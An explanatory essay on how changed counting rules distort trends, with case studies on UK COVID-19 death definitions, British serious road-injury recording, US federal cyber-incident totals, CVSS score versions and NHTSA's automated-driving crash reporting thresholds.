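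Loke and Heneghan (2020), in *Why no-one can ever recover from COVID-19 in England*, objected that a patient who recovered and died in a traffic accident three months later would still count. Such deaths become a bigger problem as an epidemic goes on. Under an open-ended rule,

daily count = deaths from COVID-19 + (living people who have ever tested positive × their daily death rate from other causes)

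Deaths caused by the virus fall as an outbreak fades, while the number of people who have ever tested positive keeps growing. Suppose 200,000 people who have tested positive are alive, and 4% of them would die of something else within a year, or about 22 a day. When the virus kills 700 people a day, those 22 deaths add only 3% to the count. When it kills 10 a day, they make up more than two thirds of the count, and if the virus vanished, the chart would still show about 22 deaths a day. Counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test mostly solves this. If 500 people a day test positive, only about 14,000 will have done so in the past 28 days, and one or two of them would die of other causes each day.

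### The switch to 28 days

On August 12, 2020, the UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* (2020) announced that all four UK nations would count deaths within 28 days of a positive test, as Scotland already did. The UK total fell from 46,706 to 41,329, as Lintern (2020) reported in *More than 5,000 people removed from UK death toll after government review*. All 5,377 removed deaths were in England. Heneghan and Oke (2020) give the English figures under the old and new definitions in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*.

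| Deaths in England | Any time after a positive test | Within 28 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total to August 12 | 42,072 | 36,695 | −13% |
| Occurring in July | 2,086 | 574 | −72% |
| Reported on August 11 | 100 | 11 | −89% |
| Reported on August 12 | 72 | 15 | −79% |

July accounted for 5% of all deaths counted under the old rule but 28% of the deaths the new rule removed. The new rule therefore changed the recent trend far more than the total. It also removed most of the steady summer toll that had made England look worse than Scotland.

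Many of the removed deaths were still COVID-19 deaths, and some of these patients had spent more than a month in intensive care. Public Health England's review of data to August 3 found 4,219 deaths beyond the 28-day limit, and doctors had put COVID-19 on the death certificate for 54% of them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated PHE measures to record COVID-19 deaths*, the statistician Sheila Bird reported that this share was 73% for deaths 29 to 42 days after the test, 48% for deaths after 43 to 60 days, and about 30% for later ones.

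The second measure, meant to include such patients, counted any death within 60 days of a positive test, plus later deaths if the certificate mentioned COVID-19. This removed only 1,668 deaths from the old English total, leaving 40,404. It measures the overall toll better but shows the trend later, because the count for people who test positive in July is not complete until well into the autumn. Bird thought any single cut-off was a mistake and proposed charting early, middle and late deaths separately, by date of test.

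Death certificates, which did not depend on tests, provided a third check. By July 31 they listed COVID-19 for 51,210 deaths in England and Wales alone, well above the UK total under either rule, largely because many people who died in the spring were never tested. The 28-day rule therefore made the trend more accurate but the total less accurate. Under the old rule, unrelated deaths in the summer had partly made up for untested deaths in the spring, but the two errors distorted the trend because they fell in different months.

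England's records held the date of each positive test and each death, so officials could immediately apply the new limit to every past day and count exactly how many deaths it removed. For China, WHO's separate columns let readers exclude the clinically diagnosed patients, but nobody had published the dates when those patients fell ill, and no file listed the people whom the early definitions had missed. Tsang and colleagues had to estimate the number of missed cases from the shape of the epidemic curve.

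The 28-day rule missed some deaths after reinfection because it counted from a person's first positive test. Someone who had tested positive in 2020, caught the virus again in January 2022 and died a week later was not included. The growing number of previously infected people, which had inflated the count under the open-ended rule, now reduced it. UKHSA's *UK Health Security Agency data series on deaths in people with COVID-19* (2022) describes how, from February 1, 2022, the agency counted the 28 days from the most recent infection, treating a positive test more than 90 days after the previous one as a new infection. The agency also revised its earlier figures and published the full series with deaths after a first infection and deaths after a reinfection shown separately. The added deaths were disproportionately from the weeks since December 2021, though UKHSA judged that they did not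 significantly change the overall trend.

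## Serious road injuries in Great Britain: a change in how police record severity

British police officers used to decide whether a person hurt in a road crash was "seriously" or "slightly" injured. From about 2015, many forces had officers record the injury instead and let software assign the severity. In forces using the new systems by 2016, recorded serious injuries rose by 20% in a year, while elsewhere they stayed flat. The old records gave the officer's judgement but not the injury, so officials could not recount past casualties exactly, unlike COVID-19 deaths in England. Statisticians instead estimated how likely each past casualty was to count as serious under the new method.

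### From an officer's judgement to a list of injuries

Police forces send the Department for Transport a record of each crash they know of that injured someone on a public road. Under the older definition in the Department's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain*, casualties are seriously injured if they are admitted to hospital as in-patients or have a fracture, concussion, internal injuries, severe cuts or certain other injuries. Officers had to judge for themselves whether a cut was severe, so two officers could classify the same cut differently.

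Most forces that changed their method adopted a system called CRASH (Collision Recording and Sharing), while London's Metropolitan Police adopted one called COPA. The officer picks the casualty's injuries from a fixed list, and the software assigns a severity based on the worst one. The list in the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* has 14 serious injuries and five slight ones, as well as death. A broken hand or a deep cut is classed as serious, and whiplash, a sprain or a shallow cut as slight. The written definition of a serious injury stayed much the same, so the change was mainly in how injuries were classified.

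Surrey adopted CRASH in 2012, about half of English forces followed in late 2015 and early 2016, and Scotland joined in 2019. By the end of 2024, 33 forces had an injury-based system. Some others still relied on officers' judgement in September 2025.

### The rise in 2016

Police across Great Britain recorded 22,144 serious injuries in 2015 and 24,101 in 2016, a rise of 9%. The Department for Transport's *Reported Road Casualties Great Britain* (2017) splits the casualties by the recording system each force used.

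| Casualties | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces using CRASH or COPA in 2016: serious | 9,869 | 11,864 | +20% |
| Forces using CRASH or COPA in 2016: slight | 87,898 | 85,351 | −3% |
| Forces using CRASH or COPA in 2016: deaths | 791 | 787 | −1% |
| Other forces: serious | 12,275 | 12,237 | 0% |
| Other forces: slight | 74,417 | 70,140 | −6% |
| Other forces: deaths | 939 | 1,005 | +7% |

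Deaths are a useful check because their definition did not change and, judging by death registrations, police miss very few of them. Deaths fell slightly in the areas with new systems, whereas they would probably have risen if crashes there had become more dangerous. This evidence is fairly weak by itself, since yearly death counts are small enough to vary by chance. Even the national increase of 62 deaths was not statistically significant.

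Comparison with the forces that kept their old systems provides a stronger check. Those forces had the same national economy, the same traffic laws and much the same weather, but no change in recording. If serious injuries had followed the same trend in the forces that switched, those forces would have recorded about 9,840 in 2016. They recorded about 2,000 more, equal to 9% of the national total for 2015. The department's preliminary estimate was that the new systems had added between 5% and 15%.

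The full effect of switching was probably larger than the table shows. The Metropolitan Police started using COPA only in November 2016, several other forces used CRASH for only part of the year, and Surrey had switched long before.

Slight injuries fell more slowly in the forces with new systems than in the others, although they should have fallen faster if the software had only moved people from "slight" to "serious". Total non-fatal casualties fell by 0.6% in those forces and by 5% in the others, so the two groups differed in more than their software. Comparing the share of casualties recorded as serious, which allows for this difference, reduces the estimated effect from about 2,000 extra serious injuries to about 1,600, or 7% of the national total.

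### A probability for each past casualty

The department asked the Office for National Statistics (ONS) for a way to produce a consistent series. This was possible partly because forces switched at different times, which let analysts separate the effect of switching from national changes in road safety. A change that applies to everyone on one date, as with US crash-reporting thresholds for automated vehicles, leaves no comparison group. The analysts also relied on the department's detailed record of each casualty, which included the type of road user, the police force, the weather and whether an officer attended.

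The ONS method, which the Department for Transport's *Annex* describes, is a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t + s × n + effects of other characteristics

where p is the probability that a casualty's record says "serious" and t is time. The value of n is 1 if the force used an injury-based system and 0 if it did not. Each force has its own starting level a, its own trend b and its own switching effect s. The separate trends matter because the share of serious injuries might already have been rising in some forces, and a model without them could attribute that rise to the software.

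After fitting the model, analysts set n to 1 for the older casualties and recalculate each probability. Suppose that switching systems multiplies the odds of a "serious" record by 1.5 in one police force, and that 1,000 cyclists injured there in 2010 each had a 10% chance of being recorded as serious under the old system. Their odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises the probability to 14.3%. Adding up the probabilities gives about 143 serious injuries instead of 100. Analysts can calculate a yearly total this way even though nobody can tell which 43 cyclists make up the difference.

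A force that has never switched provides no data for estimating s, so the department assumes the same effect as in the median force among those that have switched.

The corrected series goes back to 2004, although the Department for Transport treats that first year as only indicative because police recorded some details differently. Its *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2019) gives both versions for 2018 and their percentage changes since 2008. The approximate 2008 levels below are calculated from these figures.

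| | 2008 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries as police recorded them | about 26,000 | 25,511 | −2% |
| Serious injuries, adjusted | about 35,000 | 28,122 | −20% |
| Deaths | about 2,500 | 1,784 | −30% |

The adjustment adds about 35% to the 2008 figure but only 10% to the 2018 figure, because by 2018 many forces were already using the new systems. Without the adjustment, serious injuries appear to have barely changed in a decade. The 30% fall in deaths makes the adjusted series more believable, though it doesn't show exactly how much injuries fell. The adjusted series fell mostly before 2010 and has declined only slightly since then.

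Even the adjusted figure is far below the actual number of serious injuries, because many are never reported to the police. The department used a household travel survey to estimate that there were about 80,000 a year in 2012–2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 50,000 to 110,000. Police records for those years contain about 23,000 a year. In the counting identity, the adjustment corrects r but not c.

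### A back series that changes with each release

Analysts refit the model whenever new data arrive, so every adjusted figure for past years can change. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*, published in September 2025, put the number of people killed or seriously injured in 2024 at 29,467. By July 2026 that figure was 28,864. The entire drop of 603 was in adjusted serious injuries.

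The department's final results for 2025, published on July 30, 2026, show 29,918 people killed or seriously injured, up 4% from 2024, according to the transport research organisation TRL (2026). Of these, 28,380 were seriously injured on the adjusted measure, up from 27,262 the year before, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Killed or seriously injured casualties on UK roads rise*. In *Official figures show patchy progress road safety*, the trade magazine Highways compared official figures from two different snapshots, the new one for 2025 and the old one for 2024, and arrived at a rise of only 1.5%.

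Deaths fell by 4% in 2025, from 1,602 to 1,538, so they don't support the rise in serious injuries. More police forces switched recording systems during 2025, and estimates for forces that switched recently tend to change most as more data arrive, so the estimated rise in serious injuries may change too.

In 2024 the statistics regulator accredited the adjusted figures as official statistics, and Pont explained the decision in *Mark Pont to Gemma Brand*. In May 2026 the Department for Transport announced in *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2026) that it would now focus on the adjusted figures when presenting the number of people killed or seriously injured. The figures as police recorded them remain in the open data. Two of the four Welsh police forces have also changed how they record severity, and the Welsh Government's *Chief statistician’s update* (2026) describes tests of two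 versions of the ONS model.

The department has also recoded some old casualties exactly. Until 2020, CRASH based severity on both the injury and whether the casualty was admitted to hospital. When the department dropped the admission rule, it also recoded CRASH records back to 2012. The Department for Transport's *Revisions to road casualty statistics* reports that fewer than 1,500 casualties over eight years moved from serious to slight. But analysts use CRASH records to estimate the effect of switching, so the recoding also lowered the estimates for casualties who had never been in CRASH. The adjusted count of serious injuries fell by 2% to 3%.

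### Where the adjustment could fail

The forces that switched early may differ from those that switched late or not at all. In 2015, the forces that would be using new systems in 2016 classed 10% of their non-fatal casualties as serious, compared with 14% in the other forces. Some of that gap may reflect different crashes, since the early group includes London, where much of the traffic is slow. But if officers in the other forces were already more willing to call an injury serious, switching would raise their serious casualty count by less, and the median effect would overstate the change.

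The effect of switching has varied between police forces. Recorded serious injuries rose sharply in London but stayed fairly stable in Durham, where police had few enough casualties to check each severity against the injury and already used a method similar to CRASH's. In Gloucestershire, the adjusted figures for the years before the switch are lower than the recorded ones, perhaps because officers had been unusually ready to class injuries as serious. The Department for Transport accepts that the median assumption is unlikely to hold for every force.

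This problem affects national figures less, because errors for individual forces partly cancel out. When analysts added the data for 2020, adjusted figures changed by 2% to 8% for forces that had joined in 2019, with the largest change in Scotland. National year-to-year trends changed by less than 0.5%.

The department says the choice of model matters more than chance variation. One revision, which improved the estimates especially for London, raised the adjusted national total by 9% for 2013 but by only 1% for 2018, so the 2018 total became about 7% lower relative to 2013 than it had been before. The department expects broad trends to remain even after major changes to the model. That seems reasonable for the 20% fall over a decade, but a change of a few percent over five years would be much less reliable.

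The model also assumes that switching changes how police grade casualties without changing how many they record. This is hard to check in London, because the Metropolitan Police let people report crashes online from October 2016, a month before its officers began using COPA. Casualties in crashes that people reported themselves, online or at a police station, rose from 4,992 in 2016 to 8,256 in 2018. Most of the increase was in slight injuries, which lower the share of serious ones and could make COPA's effect look too small. The model adjusts for whether an officer attended, which should remove much of this distortion.

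Different injury-based systems may also give different results. In 2024 the department received its first data from forces using systems other than CRASH and COPA. Adding Northamptonshire's data changed the model's results so much that analysts treated the force as if it had never switched. The department planned further work in 2026 to explain the change. Once every force has an injury-based system, new casualties will need no adjustment, but the figures for earlier years will still be estimates.

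## Cyber incidents at US federal agencies: the drop in 2016

US federal agencies reported 77,183 information-security incidents in fiscal year 2015 and 30,899 in fiscal year 2016, a fall of 60%. Between those years the government stopped requiring agencies to report failed attacks and asked them not to report mishandled paper records. British police forces changed their recording systems at different times, but the large US agencies were all using the new rule by October 1, 2015, the first day of fiscal year 2016. The official total for each year uses only one of the two rules.

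### What agencies used to report

Federal agencies must report security incidents to US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does that team's work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sends Congress the yearly totals. US-CERT's *Federal Incident Reporting Guidelines* list the old incident categories, along with one for exercises.

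| Category | What it covered | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorized access | Someone got into a system or its data without permission | One hour |
| 2. Denial of service | An attack succeeded in disrupting a system | Two hours, if the agency could not stop it |
| 3. Malicious code | Harmful software installed itself successfully | Daily, or one hour if widespread |
| 4. Improper usage | A user broke the rules on acceptable use | Weekly |
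| 5. Scans, probes and attempted access | Someone looked for a way in, without compromising anything | Monthly |
| 6. Investigation | Something looked suspicious but was unconfirmed | None |

The totals also included "non-cyber" incidents, such as the loss of printed records containing personal information. Many of the incidents counted in 2015 had little to do with successful hacking. According to OMB's *Annual Report to Congress Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2016), the 24 largest agencies reported 75,087 incidents that year, of which 12,217 were non-cyber. Another 25,675 fell under "Other", and about 59% of those were attempted access, mostly scans and probes.

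The "Other" category also accounts for all of that year's increase. It grew by about 11,100 at the large agencies, while their total grew by 7,891. Without it, their count would have fallen by 6%. OMB attributed the overall rise partly to more security events and partly to better detection, but a count dominated by scans could rise simply because an agency installed a more sensitive detector.

### What changed

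Under US-CERT's new guidelines, agencies had to report an incident only when they had confirmed a compromise of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone had seen or altered data without permission or stopped a system from working. Reports of scans, phishing attempts, attempted access and thwarted exploits became voluntary. US-CERT told agencies to report exposures of paper records to their own privacy offices instead.

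Both sets of guidelines define an incident the same way, as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies or practices. Anyone who compared only the definitions would have found no break in the series, even though the counting rule had become much narrower.

US-CERT also replaced the old categories with "attack vectors", which describe how an incident happened. If an employee opens an infected email attachment, agencies now record the incident as email rather than malicious code. They rate the damage separately. Millar explained in a presentation that the change followed a 2012 revision of the government's incident-handling guide, which dropped the old categories and revised the list of vectors.

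Some labels stayed the same but changed meaning. Incidents labeled "Other" at large agencies fell from 25,675 in 2015 to 11,365 in 2016, but the 2015 category covered scans and unresolved investigations, while the 2016 category covered incidents whose method of attack was unknown or didn't fit another vector.

The guidelines took effect in October 2014, but agencies could keep using the old system for a year. Incidents could have been coded under both systems during that year, but OMB's 2015 report used only data from the old one.

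### How much of the fall the new rule explains

The large agencies reported 45,474 fewer incidents in 2016 than in 2015. The attempted-access reports within "Other" (roughly 15,100) and the non-cyber incidents together total about 27,400, or 60% of that drop. Including the rest of "Other" would raise the share to 83%. These are rough figures for what the rule could have removed, because agencies could still report attempts voluntarily and some other old categories also contained events with no confirmed impact.

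A second change in record-keeping came late in fiscal year 2016, when US-CERT and the agencies began checking the data every quarter, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress*. They removed non-cyber events, scans and duplicates, including incidents reported by both an employee and EINSTEIN, the government's automated intrusion-detection system. An earlier total for 2016 was 33,632, according to FedScoop's *Federal cyber-incidents were down in 2016*. The checks may explain much of the difference between that figure and the final total of 30,899.

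The definition of lost and stolen equipment hardly changed, so those incidents offer a small test of what caused the drop. The smaller agencies reported 342 of them in 2015 and 377 in 2016, a rise of 10%, while their total count fell by 39%. This fits the view that the overall drop came mainly from the rule. But the comparison doesn't show whether hacking changed, and these agencies accounted for only about 3% of all incidents in 2015.

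Some of the fall may have been real. The share of ordinary government users who had to log in with a secure identity card rose from 62% to 81%, and the number of agencies meeting the anti-phishing target rose from 29 to 69. Both changes should prevent some break-ins. Defense Daily reported that an official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, attributed the fall to both the reporting changes and security technology.

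Other evidence from the same year is less encouraging. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2017) found that agencies still had weaknesses in protecting their systems because they were not carrying out their security policies effectively. All 24 large agencies had continuing problems with access control and security management, according to CIO Dive. The median agency got the second-lowest of five ratings from its inspector general or another independent assessor, which means that it had written security policies but didn't apply them consistently.

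None of this shows whether successful attacks rose or fell in 2016. To find out, someone would have to identify the confirmed compromises among the 2015 reports, which would be hard because the old system collected little information about impact.

### Warnings and headlines

OMB warned that the 2016 figures were not comparable with earlier ones and did "not show a decrease in incidents from prior years". Grant Schneider, the acting federal chief information security officer, repeated the warning in a blog post.

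Federal News Network's *Post-OPM hack efforts to close cyber gaps paid off in 2016* quoted Schneider's warning despite its optimistic title. FedScoop's *FISMA 2016* reported that comparison with earlier years was "essentially impossible" but that the White House was still claiming progress. The progress the White House described was mostly in login security, monitoring and anti-phishing tools, so it did not depend on the fall in incidents.

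Officials and journalists had been less careful with the count while it was rising. GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2016) opened with the finding that cyber incidents had grown by about 1,300% since 2006. Firstpost wrote that the government was "hit by" more than 77,000 incidents in 2015, such as data thefts, although it added that few were significant breaches. Thousands of the incidents counted that year were unsuccessful scans or misplaced paper.

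### The totals since 2016

The count has stayed near its new level, but the rule has changed again.

| Fiscal year (selected) | Incidents reported | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 69,851 | +15% |
| 2015 | 77,183 | +10% |
| 2016 | 30,899 | not comparable |
| 2017 | 35,277 | +14% |
| 2018 | 31,107 | −12% |
| 2019 | 28,581 | −8% |
| 2021 | 32,509 | |
| 2022 | 29,319 (first published as 30,659) | −10% |
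| 2023 | 32,211 | +10% |

CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* date the next revision to April 1, 2017, halfway through the fiscal year. Agencies now had to report "potentially compromised" systems, whereas the previous version required reports only of confirmed compromises. The revision also dropped the instruction not to report exposures of paper records. Reporting events that an agency had found harmless remained voluntary, and US-CERT noted that the annual report might leave them out.

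Agencies followed a wider rule in the second half of 2017 than in the first, which may have contributed to the 14% increase in incidents that OMB (2017) reported for the year. But the wider rule can't have had a large and lasting effect by itself, because the total fell by 12% in 2018, its first full year.

By 2023, agencies also had to report any event they had investigated for 72 hours without working out its cause or nature, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024). The same report lowered the 2022 total by 1,340. Security Today's *Federal Agencies Reported More Than 30,000 Cyber Incidents In FY22* (2023) had described a fall of around 6% from 2021 to 2022, but with the corrected total the fall is 10%. The correction also changes the rise from 2022 to 2023 from 5% to 10%. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2024), published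 in the same month as the corrected figures, still gave the original 2022 total.

Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024) described the 2023 rise in incidents as a nearly 10% increase in cyberattacks. But the largest group of incidents, 38% of the total, involved authorized users breaking their own agency's rules. Email and phishing incidents rose from 3,011 to 6,198, while incidents with an unknown or unlisted cause fell by almost 5,500. Some of the apparent rise in phishing could therefore come from agencies identifying causes they would previously have left blank.

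Officials have also explained falls and rises differently. Security Magazine reported that OMB linked the fall in 2019 to maturing security programs but said it did not indicate a smaller threat. For the rise in 2023, agencies cited better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked incidents. Each explanation is plausible, but if better security can lower the count and better detection can raise it, the total is weak evidence of how well agencies protect themselves.

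CISA handled more than 30,000 incidents in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*. This figure describes the workload of CISA's operations center and does not extend the series of annual totals, although it resembles them.

### Why leave out failed attacks?

Suppose attackers try to break into an agency 1,000 times a year and succeed 100 times. The agency improves its defences, and the next year only 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A count of all attempts is 1,000 in both years because it includes the ones the agency blocked. A count of successful attacks falls from 100 to 50, which is the change most people would want the data to show.

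The trend is misleading in the year the definition changes. If the agency's defences get worse instead, and successful attempts double to 200 in the same year it stops counting failed ones, its published total still falls from 1,000 to 200, which looks like an 80% improvement.

There were also practical reasons for the narrower rule. Staff had been classifying causes before they notified US-CERT, which delayed warnings and revealed little about the damage. The new guidelines let them report first and analyse later, and set a one-hour deadline for reporting every confirmed compromise. Schneider argued that this helped the government concentrate on incidents that might affect its operations.

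Even after the change, serious incidents were a tiny part of the count. Agencies classed 16 of the 30,899 incidents in 2016 as "major". Major incidents fell to five in 2017, while the total rose by 14%. Both counts depend on definitions that can change, since OMB also sets the criteria for a major incident and can revise them. In 2023, incidents with a "medium" priority rating rose from 1 to 31, a change too small to see in a total of 32,000.

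Failed attacks are still worth recording because they show what attackers are trying and give a rough idea of how exposed agencies are. Agencies could publish them in a separate column from successful attacks, although the count would depend heavily on how closely each agency watches its network. AI incident databases face a similar choice about how to record near harm and attempted attacks.

### The same software flaws under two scoring systems

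Vulnerability scoring shows how a rule change affects the same records. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and many organisations use the scores to decide what to fix first. Version 3 was released in 2015, and the US National Vulnerability Database gives scores under both versions 2 and 3 for many flaws, including three famous ones from 2014.

| Flaw | Version 2 | Version 3 |
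|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, which exposed the memory of web servers | 5.0 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |
| Shellshock, which let attackers run commands remotely | 10.0 (high) | 9.8 (critical) |
| POODLE, which weakened encrypted web connections | 4.3 (medium) | 3.4 (low) |

Heartbleed's score rose mainly because of how each version treats stolen data. Version 2 rated the loss of confidentiality as "partial", because an attacker could read only pieces of a server's memory. Version 3 also considers how sensitive the stolen data are, and those pieces could include encryption keys, so the loss became "high". The formulas changed too. Version 2 combines an impact score of 2.9 with an exploitability score of 10.0:

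(0.6 × 2.9 + 0.4 × 10.0 − 1.5) × 1.176 ≈ 5.0

For a flaw like Heartbleed, version 3 simply adds the two parts, which it measures on different scales: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5.

Shellshock's score fell slightly, but its label became more severe because version 3 added a "critical" band for scores of 9.0 and above. Three flaws are too few to show how scores changed on average, but they show that a new rule can move individual records in opposite directions. A company that urgently fixed only flaws rated "high" or above would have treated Heartbleed as urgent under version 3 but not under version 2.

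## Automated-driving crashes in the United States: changing reporting thresholds

Carmakers and robotaxi companies in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Their reports are the main mandatory count of harm involving AI-driven vehicles. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, midway through a year in which the recorded number of automated-driving crashes nearly doubled. Unlike the change in British police recording, the new rule applied to everyone from the same day, which left no group under the old rule for comparison. Researchers have estimated that crashes per mile fell by about 40% in 2025, but some of that fall may be due to the rule change.

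### Who must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to *Hands Off No More* (2021), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. The order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all of the driving in at least some conditions. The order includes prototypes of these systems that still have a safety driver on board. Driver assistance (officially "Level 2") steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road the whole time. Millions of privately owned cars have it.

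A crash means any impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and another car swerves into a third. The company must report the crash only if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed the online form in August 2021 but kept the original criteria. For both automated driving and driver assistance, companies had one day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle needed towing, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, they also had to report every other crash by the 15th of the following month. A crash that only scratched a bumper therefore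 counted for automated driving but not for driver assistance, so the two totals have never been comparable.

### The 2023 and 2025 amendments

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on May 15, 2023. It mainly gave companies more time to report crashes that involved a tow or an airbag deployment but no serious injury. It also added some crashes to the count by treating a system as engaged if the driver had tried but failed to switch it on.

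NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, narrowed the reporting requirements much further. Companies must now report minor automated-driving crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or no other vehicle was involved. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious outcome was a tow. Involvement of a vulnerable road user now triggers reporting only if that person was struck, whereas earlier versions also covered a cyclist who allegedly contributed to a crash without being hit.

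| Example | Deadline in 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car bumps a stopped robotaxi from behind, causing $600 of damage | Monthly | Monthly | No report |
| A robotaxi bumps a parked car, causing $600 of damage | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| A car using driver assistance needs a tow, but no airbag deploys and nobody is hurt | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| A robotaxi needs a tow, but no airbag deploys and nobody is hurt | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
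| An airbag deploys, with either technology, and nobody is hurt | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, with either technology | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| A cyclist's swerve leads a car using driver assistance to dent a fence | 1 day | 1 day | No report |

The threshold also changes the mix of reported crashes, because it mostly removes those in which someone else hit the automated vehicle. Suppose that in 100 minor crashes, other vehicles hit robotaxis 80 times and robotaxis hit something 20 times. If half of the 80 but none of the 20 cause less than $1,000 of damage, 60 crashes remain, and the share in which the robotaxi hit something rises from 20% to 33%. Robotaxis would appear to be driving worse even though their driving had not changed.

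### NHTSA's reasons and the objections

NHTSA wanted to spend less time on reports that rarely led to investigations. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) states that "fender bender" reports are less likely to provide useful information, and estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework* explains that the amendment was also part of a federal plan to speed up the development of automated vehicles. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order altogether.

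Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some required reports and did little about companies that underreport. Requiring reports of minor crashes could also improve safety. If an automated vehicle often brakes for no reason, other drivers will rear-end it, and a cluster of minor crashes might reveal the fault before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA accepts that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, but replies that it still receives reports of the more severe cases and also uses consumer complaints and news stories.

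In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order for three years. Some commenters wanted companies to also report their mileage. NHTSA refused because it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction and concludes that crash counts under the order can't support claims about comparative safety without further work. NHTSA also declined to change the 30-second window, partly because a change might make trends harder to compare with those under earlier versions of the order. That is a good reason, but it applies equally to the $1,000 threshold.

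In May 2026 NHTSA kept the order unchanged and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. It now expects about 5,425 reportable automated-driving crashes a year, roughly five times the number recorded in 2025, so industry growth will probably soon raise the raw count by more than the narrower rule lowers it.

### Did crashes per mile fall in 2025?

In one case study, Mengesha and colleagues used NHTSA's data to count 537 automated-driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that automated vehicles drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They estimated a 91% probability that crashes per mile were falling while mileage grew. But they describe a single set of reporting criteria for both years and make no allowance for the change to them in June.

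The new rule seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in the crash rate. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes, 740 more than companies reported. Fleets were growing, so more of the year's miles probably came after the rule changed on June 16 than before. If 60% did, the rule would have had to exclude about 70% of the crashes in that period to account for the difference.

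The mileage is uncertain, however. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from the mileage of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. If the share was 68%, the industry would have driven about 137 million miles in 2025, and the rule would need to remove only about 35% of later crashes to explain the fall. A 49% share makes the fall larger and harder to attribute to the rule.

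A better check is to count only crashes that companies had to report under every version of the order. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combined the files from before and after June 2025 and removed duplicates. The last column below is Jang's totals for the whole period minus those for 2021–2024, so it includes the final five and a half months of the old rule.

| Automated-driving crashes | 2021–2024 | January 2025–August 2026 |
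|---|---|---|
| All | 828 | 1,622 |
| Injury or airbag | 103 (12%) | 216 (13%) |
| Injury, airbag or tow of the other party's vehicle | 119 (14%) | 265 (16%) |
| Injury, airbag or tow of any vehicle | 243 (29%) | 809 (50%) |

If the new rule had removed 70% of crashes from the data, nearly all of them minor, the share involving an injury or airbag deployment should have roughly tripled. It barely changed, which suggests that the rule had a smaller effect, but the evidence is not conclusive because the vehicles changed too. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes, compared with 3% of crashes with a human supervisor on board. As more robotaxis drive empty, fewer crashes can injure an occupant.

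Almost all companies' injury and airbag crashes were reportable throughout, so they also allow a rough estimate of the trend. The mileage figures from Mengesha and colleagues imply about 113 million miles up to the end of 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Waymo's published milestones suggest that it drove about 15 million miles a month in early 2026, which at the averaged market share implies around 200 million miles for the whole industry from January to August. Crashes with an injury or airbag deployment then fell 39%, from 0.91 to 0.56 per million miles. If Waymo's share was 68%, industry mileage was lower and the fall was 23%. On the same two assumptions, the rate for all crashes fell only slightly more, by 43% or 28%, so the new rule may explain little of the fall. Some of the drop in injuries could still come from robotaxis driving empty.

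Including every tow removes almost all of the improvement. The same calculation then gives 2.15 crashes per million miles in the first period and 2.09 in the second, and using the lower mileage figure, the rate rises by 22%. Tows are a poor measure of severity here because robotaxi operators collect any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is a knocked sensor. Across the whole period, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle needed one. But a tow is one of NHTSA's criteria for a five-day report, so someone who used those reports as a fixed measure of serious crashes could easily miss a real improvement.

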